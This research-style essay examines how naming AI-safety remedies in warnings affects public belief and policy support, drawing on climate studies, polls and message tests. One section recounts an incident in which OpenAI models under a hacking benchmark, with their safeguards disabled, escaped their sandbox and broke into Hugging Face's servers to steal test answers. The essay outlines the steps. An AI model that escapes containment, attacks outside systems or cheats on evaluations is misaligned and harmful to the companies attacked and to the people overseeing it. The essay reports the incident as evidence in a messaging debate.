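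Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz reported in 2016 that they had told some of more than 650 participants about solar geoengineering, in this case a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Those participants made more effort to reduce emissions than the others, apparently because they saw the spraying itself as a threat. They would have been expected to make less effort if they had treated the proposal as an easy fix.

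A remedy may therefore reassure people or alarm them, depending on what it involves. For AI, external audits sound routine. A treaty that let governments shut down data centres might alarm some readers and persuade others that the danger must be serious. The geoengineering result does not establish the second reaction, since people seem to have feared the remedy, not to have revised their view of global warming. (Some people respond to a remedy they dislike by doubting the problem, which is solution aversion.)

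The climate evidence also applies less well to AI policy because AI campaigners who name a remedy, such as mandatory testing, want that remedy adopted. Climate campaigners want emissions cuts and worry that carbon removal will distract people from them. If readers conclude that mandatory testing would make AI safer, that gives them no reason to oppose it and may be why they support it.

Any support lost would be for remedies other than the one in the message. Someone who expects testing to solve the problem may see less need for a treaty, just as Roniger's more hopeful readers were less supportive of a pause but still supported a regulator. The carbon removal findings are therefore a useful warning for an advocate who wants a drastic measure and mentions a mild one as a first step. They are also relevant to messages that describe technical safety research, because readers may conclude that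 scientists can handle the danger without a law.

### Safeguards for an AI that might suffer

One experiment on AI varied whether safeguards existed, but the danger was to the AI system. In the survey for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, AI researchers were much less supportive of a company's AI project when the scenario ruled out safeguards than when it did not mention them. The safeguards were meant to make painful experiences less likely for a model that might have subjective experience, the capacity to feel and to perceive the world from its own point of view.

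The question differs greatly from a warning about AI catastrophe. Participants did not have to believe that they or anyone else were in danger. The company already had the measures in place, whereas most AI remedies are laws that a government has yet to pass. Participants also judged whether a project was acceptable, not how likely a harm was or whether anyone could prevent it. Someone might support the project with safeguards because they thought the safeguards made suffering unlikely, or because taking precautions made the company seem more decent.

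## Whether it matters which remedy is named

An advocate who adds a remedy to a warning has to choose one, and readers who welcome safety tests may strongly dislike a treaty. Some of those readers may still worry about AI, while others may start to doubt that AI is dangerous because they dislike the remedy, a response known as solution aversion.

### When people doubt a threat because they dislike the remedy

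In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) argued that Republicans are more sceptical of climate science than Democrats partly because many Republicans are averse to the policies that usually accompany it. They tested the idea in four studies, three on environmental problems and one on crime.

In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy to address it. For some, the policy emphasised a carbon tax or other government regulation, and for others it emphasised the free market, for example through innovative green technology. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of Republicans in the regulation group believed temperatures would rise at least as much as stated, compared with 55% in the free-market group. The policy made no difference to what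 Democrats believed.

Liberals reacted similarly in the crime study. When the proposed answer to violent break-ins was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen.

A 33-point gap is very large for a change to the policy named in a short text, but its size is very uncertain. The samples ranged from 120 to 188 people. If half of the largest sample were Republicans, split evenly between the two policies, the margin of error on the gap would be nearly 19 points either way.

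Both groups read about a remedy, so the comparison doesn't show how many Republicans would have believed the statement about warming on its own. If 55% would have, mentioning regulation reduced belief, and an advocate should leave it out. If 22% would have, mentioning regulation did no harm, and the free-market policy persuaded people who would otherwise have doubted the warming.

Readers may also have been judging the messenger. A Republican who reads a call for a carbon tax might infer that a political opponent wrote the text and trust its figures less. This differs from denying a problem to avoid a policy, and an advocate could address it by having a Republican deliver the warning.

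No one seems to have repeated the experiment directly or tried it with AI as the topic, but some related work supports its finding. A study co-written by Graham Dixon of Ohio State University argues that conservatives accept climate change more readily when messages highlight free-market solutions. In an online experiment with 368 Americans, responses to news stories about business solutions to food waste and wildfires varied with political ideology, as solution aversion predicts.

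Other attempts to win over conservatives have failed. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2026 attempt by Voit and colleagues to repeat an experiment that phrased environmental appeals in terms of conservative values. In two studies, the appeals did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. Voit and colleagues changed the moral language, not the remedy, so their result doesn't refute Campbell and Kay, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on one unrepeated experiment.

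*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* reports a much larger test, of 11 climate messages on 51,224 people in 60 countries. It found no significant difference in how the messages changed the climate beliefs of liberals and conservatives. The test did not compare remedies, so it provides little evidence about solution aversion, but it does suggest that conservatives don't generally react against climate messages.

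Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025), in *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, surveyed 1,516 Republicans in December 2024. They found more support for adapting to climate change, through measures such as stricter building codes, than for cutting emissions. Support for adaptation was higher still when the questions mentioned only extreme weather, not climate change. Apparently, aversion can also spread from a disputed problem to a remedy that people would otherwise accept.

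### No remedy, a mild one or a controversial one

Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, came closer to the choice that AI advocates face, because some of their participants read a warning with no remedy. In late 2015 they had 2,453 Americans read an excerpt from a newspaper article by an invented scientist about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version described only the danger, and the other two also proposed a law, either mild or controversial. For flu, the mild law would put up signs about hand-washing in restaurants and public buildings, and the controversial law would require all Americans to get a flu shot every year.

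Participants then rated the scientist's credibility from 1 to 8. The table shows how much each law changed that rating compared with the threat-only version, and how controversial readers found the law on a five-point scale.

| Topic | Credibility with the mild law | Credibility with the controversial law | Controversy rating, mild law | Controversy rating, controversial law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
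| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* | 1.96 | 3.64 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* | 2.36 | 3.20 |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 | 2.84 | 3.51 |

(An asterisk marks a significant difference from the threat-only version.)

Only the law requiring flu shots, which readers rated the most controversial of the eight, reduced the scientist's credibility. The mild laws had no significant negative effect on it. This counts somewhat against Soares's view that a modest request makes a warning look suspicious, though a sign about hand-washing is less out of proportion to flu than an annual report is to human extinction.

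The three gains are less secure than the one loss. Both versions with a law also said that the problem threatened everyone and needed urgent action, so the extra urgency may have contributed to the gains. The gains passed only the usual 5% threshold, in a set of eight comparisons. Beall and colleagues also asked about the scientist rather than the danger, and someone can think a scientist less caring for wanting compulsory vaccination but still believe the warning about flu.

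Naming a drastic remedy may make a problem seem more serious. In April 2024, researchers gave 2,509 Americans the same short explanation of how carbon emissions warm the planet. One group read nothing more, a second also read about ways to cut emissions, a third about solar geoengineering, and a fourth about both. Reading about geoengineering made people more concerned about global warming, unless they also read about cutting emissions. None of the additional texts detectably changed support for policies to cut emissions.

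Under solution aversion, reading about an alarming remedy should reduce concern. One possible reason for the difference is familiarity. Republicans have heard arguments against carbon taxes for decades, whereas few participants in the 2024 experiment had heard of geoengineering. They may have taken the proposal as a sign of how worried scientists were. Most Americans have probably not formed a view of an AI treaty or a compute limit either. If so, naming such a remedy could make a warning more convincing today but less convincing once the parties have taken sides.

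### What solution aversion predicts for AI

The predictions of solution aversion depend on which remedies a reader dislikes. The table gives these predictions, which no one has tested, for two kinds of voter.

| Remedy in the warning | Voters who distrust the government | Voters who fear losing to China |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Much more doubt about the threat, because officials would decide which models companies may release | Some more doubt, because approval takes time that Chinese companies could use |
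| Mandatory testing | Less doubt than licensing causes, especially if independent organisations do the testing | Little more doubt, if the tests are quick |
| Compute limit | Much more doubt, because the state would cap what companies may build | Much more doubt, if the limit binds only American companies |
| Treaty | Much more doubt, because foreign governments would gain influence too | Little more doubt if they expect China to comply, much more if they expect it to cheat |

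Export controls on AI software and hardware should have the opposite effect on the second group. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported them, the widest partisan gap in the survey. A warning paired with export controls might persuade some readers who would dismiss the same warning paired with a compute limit, as the free-market policy may have done for Republicans in Campbell and Kay's experiment. But export controls would not stop an American company from losing control of its own model, so an advocate who feared that would be winning support for a policy that doesn't address it.

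*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), written for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, tested the argument about winning the AI race. It showed voters an unattributed quotation from David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, saying that the United States must do everything it can to help its companies win and must get "a lot of red tape out of the way". Some 35% agreed and 21% disagreed.

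Distrust of government may matter less than the table implies. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found that neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulating AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Democrats and Republicans differed by only two to six points on the main safety questions. A doctoral dissertation based on survey data from the European Union and the United States, however, found political affiliation to be a strong predictor. If Republicans mostly like safety standards, a warning that names those standards should provoke little solution aversion. Licensing, compute limits and treaties could still provoke it, since people who approve of "regulation" may not have had those policies in mind.

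### How popular the remedies are

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for public oversight of AI, polled voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The table shows five of the choices it gave them.

| Preferred option | Share | Alternative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | 78% | No regulation | 8% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | 66% | Ban on systems more powerful than today's | 21% |
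| Temporary ban | 63% | No regulation | 17% |
| Required review | 65% | Voluntary review | 22% |
| Standards led by the government | 62% | Standards led by companies | 24% |

Respondents preferred standards to a ban by 45 points, and a ban to no regulation by 46. A campaigner for a moratorium and an industry lobbyist could each accurately quote the result that suits their side.

Voters who chose mandatory standards were responding to a danger and a policy at once. The option would require companies to address extreme risks, and its wording listed two: AI creating bioweapons and AI evading human control. The institute did not report a version that left the dangers out, so it is unknown how much of the 78% depended on them. The wording may also have favored standards over the ban, because the ban option was described only as barring more powerful systems.

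Toscano and Stone kept the remedy fixed and varied the harm. They asked voters whether AI companies should face major fines or penalties in five situations. Support was about the same if a chatbot convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide (70%), an AI system gave instructions to a terrorist (70%) or one went rogue and shut down a power plant (69%). It fell to 58% for a major error in a legal case and 43% for wrong answers given to a student. These penalties would come after the harm, however, so they would be of little use if a catastrophe killed everyone.

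Their survey of almost 6,200 Americans also included a randomised experiment. Each person learned that a Democratic or a Republican candidate in their district supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centres. They then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties, particularly with their own party's voters, while the other two positions tended to reduce support or make little difference. The experiment shows that the choice of AI policy can matter to voters, but it did not involve catastrophe, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote. The Institute for Family Studies had also already campaigned against limits on state regulation.

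Lundgren and Tallberg's study is the largest experiment to vary the features of AI regulation. It uses a conjoint design, in which people choose between proposals whose features the researchers set at random. Each participant saw nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Because the features vary independently, researchers can measure how often people chose proposals with one feature, such as international rules, across all variations of the other two.

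The aim of a proposal affected people's choices most. They chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. They preferred proposals from governments to those from technology firms by only about three points, and international rules to national ones by a similar margin. But in China and the United States, the two countries any treaty would most need, participants did not favor international rules. Chinese participants preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

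Before choosing, all participants read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in each area, including dangers such as job losses, surveillance and weapons beyond human control. The study therefore compared remedies only after a mild mention of danger. The dissertation on Europe and the United States instead varied the risk, assigning 1,310 people to read about disinformation, job losses or the safety of children online. It did not compare remedies.

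Only very small experiments have tried to change American opinion on the international control of superintelligence. One, with 39 participants, asked people to think through whom they would trust with sole control of such a system. The other, with 40, asked people to imagine being a US president deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither significantly changed attitudes to cooperation, but both could easily have missed a real effect. With about 20 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of around 0.9 standard deviations, which is far larger than most messages achieve. Detecting an effect of 0.2 with the same probability would require about 390 people per group. The two results are therefore compatible with a useful effect, no effect or a harmful one.

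### Popular remedies leave less room to move

A ceiling effect can also distort comparisons between remedies. Suppose that 80% of people already back safety tests and 50% back a compute limit, and that a message wins over one in five of those who remain. Support for tests would rise by 4 points and support for the compute limit by 10. An advocate who looked only at the gains would wrongly conclude that compute limits make the better remedy. (The figures are invented.)

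*How does framing influence preference for multiple solutions to societal problems?* reports a similar result from an experiment on other subjects. Researchers tried to make people favour several solutions to a problem at once by stressing its many causes, effects or solutions. The wording had little effect on that preference, or on how severe or urgent people thought the problem was. The researchers attributed this to most people in the control group already wanting several solutions.

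That starting point may be good news for advocates. Voters who pick standards over a ban when forced to choose may be happy to have standards, export controls and a treaty together. Focus groups have also preferred specific measures to a general call for "more regulation", which suggests a longer list need not put people off.

### Wanting a remedy and believing in it

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. People can want a guarantee without thinking that engineers can provide one. Similarly, the 84% who said Congress should make sure someone deals with the risk of losing control of AI may not think Congress can do so. Pew found low confidence in government regulation, which suggests that many people support rules they expect to fail.

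According to Witte's model, a remedy can stop fear from turning into denial only if readers believe it would work, so popularity alone is a poor guide to which remedy to name. An off switch might poll better than mandatory testing but do less to reassure readers who doubt it would work.

People's support for a policy tends to go with their beliefs about what it will do. The economist Stantcheva and her co-authors surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries about climate policy and found that support depended on whether respondents thought a policy would cut emissions, how they thought it would affect poorer households, and how they thought it would affect their own. In their experiment, videos that explained how the policies worked raised support, while videos that described only the effects of climate change did not. If the same holds for AI, advocates would probably do better with a remedy they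 can explain in a few sentences. For example, a rule that inspectors must test a model for dangerous abilities before the company may release it is easier to picture than a cap on training compute.

The second half of that result does not fully apply to AI, because Roniger's fear article did raise support for regulating AI. Most people had already heard a great deal about climate change, while AI catastrophe was newer to them.

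Telling people that a remedy works affects their belief in it less than the choice of remedy does. *Public acceptability of nudging and taxing to reduce consumption* reports an experiment on health policies in which some participants read that a policy was effective, some also read figures for its effect, and others read neither. The belief that smaller food portions or packages would work rose from 3.06 without evidence to 3.36 with the claim and 3.59 with the figures. Across all the policies, the evidence accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in belief, compared with 1.4% for which policy it was and 3% for whether it targeted alcohol, tobacco or food. If people respond similarly to AI policies, an advocate will gain more by choosing a remedy that people already find plausible than by arguing for an implausible one.

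Remedies for AI probably differ most in how hard they are to enforce. A government can test a model if the company hands it over. To enforce a compute limit, officials must also know who owns large numbers of advanced chips and how the owners are using them. A treaty also requires checking on rival governments. A voter could like all three policies equally and still think some are much more likely to work than others.

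Neither the AI Policy Institute nor Lundgren and Tallberg report whether people think anyone could enforce a treaty or a compute limit. Americans' indifference between national and international rules might reflect doubts that China would comply. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest instead that people in the leading AI powers have less to gain from sharing control, as studies of trade and environmental politics have found. Vance has said that China might not join a pause, but one politician's remark doesn't show how common this doubt is. A survey could find out by asking how likely the United States and China would each be to keep to a treaty limiting AI if they signed one.

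### Remedies tested in warnings and remedies tested in polls

A halt to AI development is the remedy most often proposed in the warnings that have been tested. Three of the articles and videos in the Existential Risk Observatory's April 2023 study proposed one. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* also called for a cap on the computing power used in training and for international agreements to enforce it. But no participants read a version of the article without its proposals, so we can't tell how much of its effect came from the compute limits or treaties in particular.

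Neither the promise to protect workers in Battiston and colleagues' experiment nor the efforts described in Roniger's hopeful articles focused on a single policy. An FDA-style agency, which is close to licensing, came up only in the questions Roniger asked after the articles.

The polls on mandatory standards, required review, export controls and penalties for AI companies measured only how popular these remedies are. Some of the questions mentioned catastrophic dangers, but none compared the same warning with and without the remedy. Mandatory testing is the obvious remedy to try first in a warning, because most voters in both parties already want something like it. An experiment that named a treaty would be more informative, because Soares would expect the treaty to make the danger more believable, while solution aversion implies that some readers would find the danger less believable.

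## Whether the remedy needs a catastrophic warning at all

An advocate of mandatory safety tests could argue for them without mentioning catastrophe, by pointing to lost jobs or to chatbots that harm children. Two US research firms, Engagious and Blue Rose Research, and the Seismic Foundation have tested messages relevant to this choice. None of them compared the same remedy with and without a catastrophic warning, but their results give some idea of which parts of such a message people accept easily and which they resist.

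### From lost jobs to catastrophe to policy

In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a message to show how much they approve of what they are hearing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

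Engagious expected that it would have to start with worries people already had, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and only then turn to regulation. In its final form, the script began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It went on to an example of a recent AI incident, then to three future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to control others, and AI itself threatening humans. It ended with six policies:

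- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies report worrying incidents.
- Companies keep a "kill switch" that can turn AI off in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States may pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centres.

In the first round, participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This is the best evidence so far that a remedy doesn't need the catastrophic warning. If people wanted a kill switch mainly because they feared catastrophe, those who dismissed the danger should have supported one much less.

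Those people had still heard about jobs and children, which may have persuaded them, or they may have needed no persuading. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll strongly favoured an off switch without having heard any script. A 2026 national survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which is part of a university and not a campaign, found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI.

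The first script was less successful at making catastrophe believable. Its reason to worry was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of the danger. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of a real event.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the company's machines and stole credentials. It spread through several internal clusters over a weekend and reached some internal datasets. The company's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, but Hugging Face did not yet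 know which AI model was responsible.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could hack. To see the most they could do, it had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The attack then unfolded in four steps:

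1. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through a server inside OpenAI. They discovered an unknown flaw in that server's software.
2. They exploited the flaw and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.
3. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test.
4. They broke into Hugging Face's servers, using stolen credentials and other unknown flaws, and took the solutions from its database.

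According to OpenAI, all the evidence suggests that the models were fixated on solving the test. They attacked another company to cheat. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies spoke.

The incident supports part of a warning about loss of control, because the models escaped from a closed environment and attacked a company that was not part of the test. It doesn't show that an AI system could kill millions of people. The damage was limited, and Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with the company's public models and datasets. To believe the rest of the warning, a listener still has to accept that more capable systems could do the same thing with far worse results.

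Engagious reports that most participants in the second round had not heard of the incident, and that many were horrified. It also reports a "sizable persuasive effect": future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

Participants also began to mention films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make an AI takeover seem like fantasy. Engagious thinks the films helped by giving people a familiar comparison for the danger, possibly because the new script included an admission that the risk sounded like a Hollywood film. Both could be right if a film makes a warning sound silly only until the listener hears of a real case that resembles it.

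### Why the two rounds cannot measure the remedy's effect

Every group heard a warning about catastrophe followed by policies, so they all belong in the same cell of the two-by-two design. No group heard the warning or the policies alone, and there was no control group. The dials could record how much people liked the kill switch after hearing everything else, but not whether the kill switch changed what they thought of the threat.

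Comparing July with August does not help, because Engagious changed the warning but not the remedy. Even the effect of the new warning is uncertain. When Engagious added the incident and the remarks about science fiction, it also replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing," which scored much better. The two rounds were also different conversations, and one horrified participant could have influenced the rest of the group. Engagious does not report the groups' sizes or dial scores.

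News coverage also changed between the rounds. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both gone public with the news before the first round, but OpenAI posted further details on each of that round's two days, and Fortune (2026) reported on the second day that information was still arriving piecemeal. Listeners in August may have been more willing to believe such a story because there had been three more weeks of AI news, even if they had missed this item.

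Engagious reports that catastrophe became much more believable, but does not mention support for the six policies rising as a result. Conservatives were still only "grudgingly" willing to accept regulation and still preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. If support did stay the same, it may already have been too high to rise much, or it may not have depended on fear of catastrophe. In either case, an advocate who wanted only these six policies would have gained little from a better warning.

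Some participants doubted that the remedies would work. Liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of these men favoured a stronger remedy, a binding international agreement, whereas solution aversion would have led them to play down the danger.

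### Extinction came last of six themes

The Seismic Foundation's test, reported by Trippenbach and colleagues in November 2025, was larger and produced a ranking. It tested 18 messages of similar length on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

The method was MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random. The person picked the most compelling and the least compelling of the four. A simple way to score a message is

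score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

A message would score +1 if everyone always picked it as the most compelling, and −1 if everyone always picked it as the least compelling.

Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk came last and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

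The result for weapons of mass destruction complicates Trippenbach and colleagues' case against catastrophic warnings. An attack with such a weapon would be a catastrophe by most definitions, including the FRONTIER Act's, and messages about such attacks appealed particularly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. The test is therefore stronger evidence against warnings of extinction than against warnings of catastrophe in general.

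Each message came up about 3,500 times, so extinction probably did not rank last by chance, but it might have because of poor wording. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," scored so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme. The other two messages in that theme averaged zero. The three extinction messages could also have been poorly worded, and their low scores across demographic groups would not rule this out, because every group saw the same three.

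The therapist message names no remedy. Trippenbach and colleagues compared the messages by theme and by tactic, such as stressing risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story, but not by whether they proposed a policy. Even if one of the 18 messages mentioned a law, its score could not show how much that mention contributed.

#### Compelling messages and changed minds

A MaxDiff score rates a message only relative to the others tested. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the average score is always about zero, however good or bad the messages are. The invented figures below show how much four messages might change support for regulation in two scenarios.

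| Message | Change in support, first world | Change in support, second world |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +9 points | +1 point |
| Children | +8 points | 0 points |
| Weapons | +6 points | −2 points |
| Extinction | +5 points | −5 points |

If people always picked the message that moved them most, MaxDiff would rank the messages the same way in both worlds. But an advocate should use the extinction message in the first world if no other is available, and avoid it in the second.

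People may not pick the message that changes their opinion most, either. Someone who has worried for a year about losing their job may find a sentence about jobs the most compelling of the four because it repeats what they already think. A sentence about extinction might seem far-fetched to the same person but give them something new to consider. Roniger's fear article changed opinions even though readers found it less credible than the others.

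Seismic wanted to know which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition, but it measured preferences, not action. Its focus groups also gave a reason for caution about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about the subject but rarely connected it with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Social Change Lab's British trial avoids some of these problems because it measured willingness to act in randomly assigned groups. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index of mobilisation, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Extinction has now ranked last under two quite different methods, so bad wording is a less likely explanation, though the methods gave different results for jobs. The index also doesn't show how many fewer people acted after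 reading about extinction, and more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

Trippenbach and colleagues call for controlled studies that show people different descriptions of AI risk and measure what they then think and do. Seismic does not appear to have published another message test since.

### A forecast of mass unemployment and a plan

Blue Rose Research tested a message much closer in form to a warning paired with a remedy. The slides of Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, from March 2026, include the script of an example advertisement. It forecasts that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and describes a future of "mass unemployment, foreclosures, and chaos" in which corporations keep the profits. Then it offers a three-part plan:

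- Anyone who loses a job to AI gets a new one, with their income protected up to $250,000.
- The government guarantees their family's healthcare.
- They keep their home as long as they are willing to work.

Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for the remedy. Blue Rose pooled survey experiments from January 2025 to March 2026 on more than 1,000 short videos made in the style of social media posts. It found that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

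Blue Rose had reason to think such a plan would appeal. In its March survey, 79% of Americans were worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, and only 26% trusted leaders who said AI would not cause widespread job losses. A forecast without a plan would therefore confirm what many people already feared.

The experiments cannot show whether the plan helped, because Blue Rose does not report a version of the message without it. Battiston and colleagues, who also combined a forecast about jobs with a promise, do not report a version without the promise either. The Blue Rose experiments also measured support for a party, and viewers might prefer Democrats after seeing the advertisement without wanting AI regulated. The plan itself would compensate workers without restricting AI development.

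Blue Rose also had evidence that people take the larger danger seriously. When it asked about AI becoming more intelligent than humans, 69% of respondents expected this to be mostly harmful and 17% mostly beneficial. Blue Rose did not report testing an advertisement based on that fear.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejected the whole exercise. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls the slides a Democratic Party messaging document and makes several specific objections:

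- The survey forced people to choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit, as if the two always conflicted.
- It used loaded language about a "rigged" economy before measuring opinion.
- Blue Rose emphasised the 69% and buried a more balanced result, in which 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic.
- The forecast that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs has no credible basis, so Blue Rose was "optimizing disinformation".

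The first objection is fair. In the survey's main question on priorities, 58% preferred helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and 20% preferred incentives for technology companies. But the incentives option included the words "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs," which few people would endorse.

The second criticism is harder to sustain. In December 2025, Blue Rose asked whether the economy was rigged. It asked about AI and workers in a separate survey the following March, so the earlier question could not have primed the later answers. On the third, ITIF is also selective. It compares two figures from one slide but leaves out another question on that slide, in which 39% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and only 18% were optimistic.

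The objection to the forecast matters most for other advocates. The slides give no source for the 75%. If the advertisement worked because people believed an exaggerated number, a campaigner who used a defensible one should expect a smaller effect. Likewise, if a warning about catastrophe works because it presents a guess as an established probability, presenting it as a guess should weaken the effect.

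### What the sponsors wanted to find

All of these organisations were looking for messages that serve a purpose. Blue Rose measured votes for one party. Seismic uses media to create urgency about AI and encourage action, according to *Sander Volten*, a Women's Forum profile of its founder. Engagious does not name a client, but it calls one of its scripts "pro-safety" and the other the opposition.

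A sponsor can influence the results without falsifying anything. Engagious rewrote its pro-safety script after the first round to fix the parts that had failed. It describes the opposing script as a collection of weak arguments, including miraculous claims about health, food and the economy that participants did not believe. A script written by the AI industry's own advisers might have done better, so people's rejection of the weak version is weak evidence of how the case for safety would fare in a real campaign.

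Testing many messages creates a different problem, because luck inflates the top result. Suppose that 1,000 videos each truly raise support by 1 point, and that each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, meaning that chance typically moves it about that far up or down. The top video will appear to raise support by about 4 points. A campaign would reasonably choose that video, but it should expect to gain only 1 point. Blue Rose's comparison between topics is less vulnerable to this because it draws on many videos.

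Social Change Lab has interests too. In its funding proposal on Manifund, it promises to advise AI advocacy groups and brief their funders. The Climate Emergency Fund is one of its donors, and the lab's founder worked with the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. In its trial, descriptions of environmental harms mobilised people most. There is no evidence that these connections affected the result, and the researchers randomised the trial and registered their plans in advance, which left them less freedom to steer it. They still chose which environmental harm to describe and how vividly.

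These choices affect real campaigns. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, launched a campaign in February 2026 that could cost up to $8 million. Hardin (2026) writes in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the campaign is aimed at the millions of Americans who already feel AI's impact.

### Whether nearer harms lead to the right laws

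Even if messages about jobs and children win more support, the laws they produce may not prevent a catastrophe, as Soares objects. In a 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence, Social Change Lab itself says that victories such as San Francisco's ban on facial recognition technology dealt with specific harms and not with the larger risks from AI.

One of Engagious's six policies would give citizens more say over data centres. This addresses complaints about noise, water and electricity, but a company that loses one site can build on another. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025; those delays did not require anyone to test a model.

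The essay argues that narrow campaigns can grow. After Molly Russell, a British teenager, died and a coroner partly blamed online content, public anger helped produce the Online Safety Act. The government has since extended the Act several times, including to AI chatbots. In the United States, California passed a law on AI companions in the same 2025 session as its first law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. That timing doesn't show that concern about companions helped pass the catastrophic-risk law. The essay concedes that the step from nearer harms to rules for the most powerful models is the least proven part of its argument, and that state laws still do not require independent evaluation before release.

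PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing more powerful AI, wants public support for dealing with catastrophe directly. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the group but said they could not act without public support. Voters who want protection from job losses would not give that politician a mandate for a pause. PauseAI therefore warns of catastrophe explicitly and presents a pause as a workable answer to it. The approach has attracted few people so far. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300.

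A small movement could still affect what a law contains. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of why the country needs it. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that developers would have to report dangerous events only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report the incident that the sponsors cited.

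A voter who fears losing control of AI has more reason to notice that exception than one who simply likes the idea of a kill switch, because developers may first see a model escape during a test.

The same problem could arise with mandatory testing. A poll would count people who want testing for their children's sake and people who want it to prevent a catastrophe as supporters of the same policy. Suppose Congress then offered a bill that required companies to check whether chatbots encourage children to harm themselves, but not whether a model could escape or help build a weapon. The first group could accept the bill and stop campaigning, even though the second would have gained almost nothing.

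## What experiment would settle the question

One experiment could test all three views by crossing three warning conditions with five remedy conditions. Each message would contain no warning, a warning about a nearer harm (lost jobs or chatbots that harm children) or a warning about catastrophe. It would also propose no remedy, mandatory testing, licensing, a compute limit or a treaty. This would extend the two-by-two design to fifteen groups, and a sixteenth group would read nothing.

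### Many texts in each group

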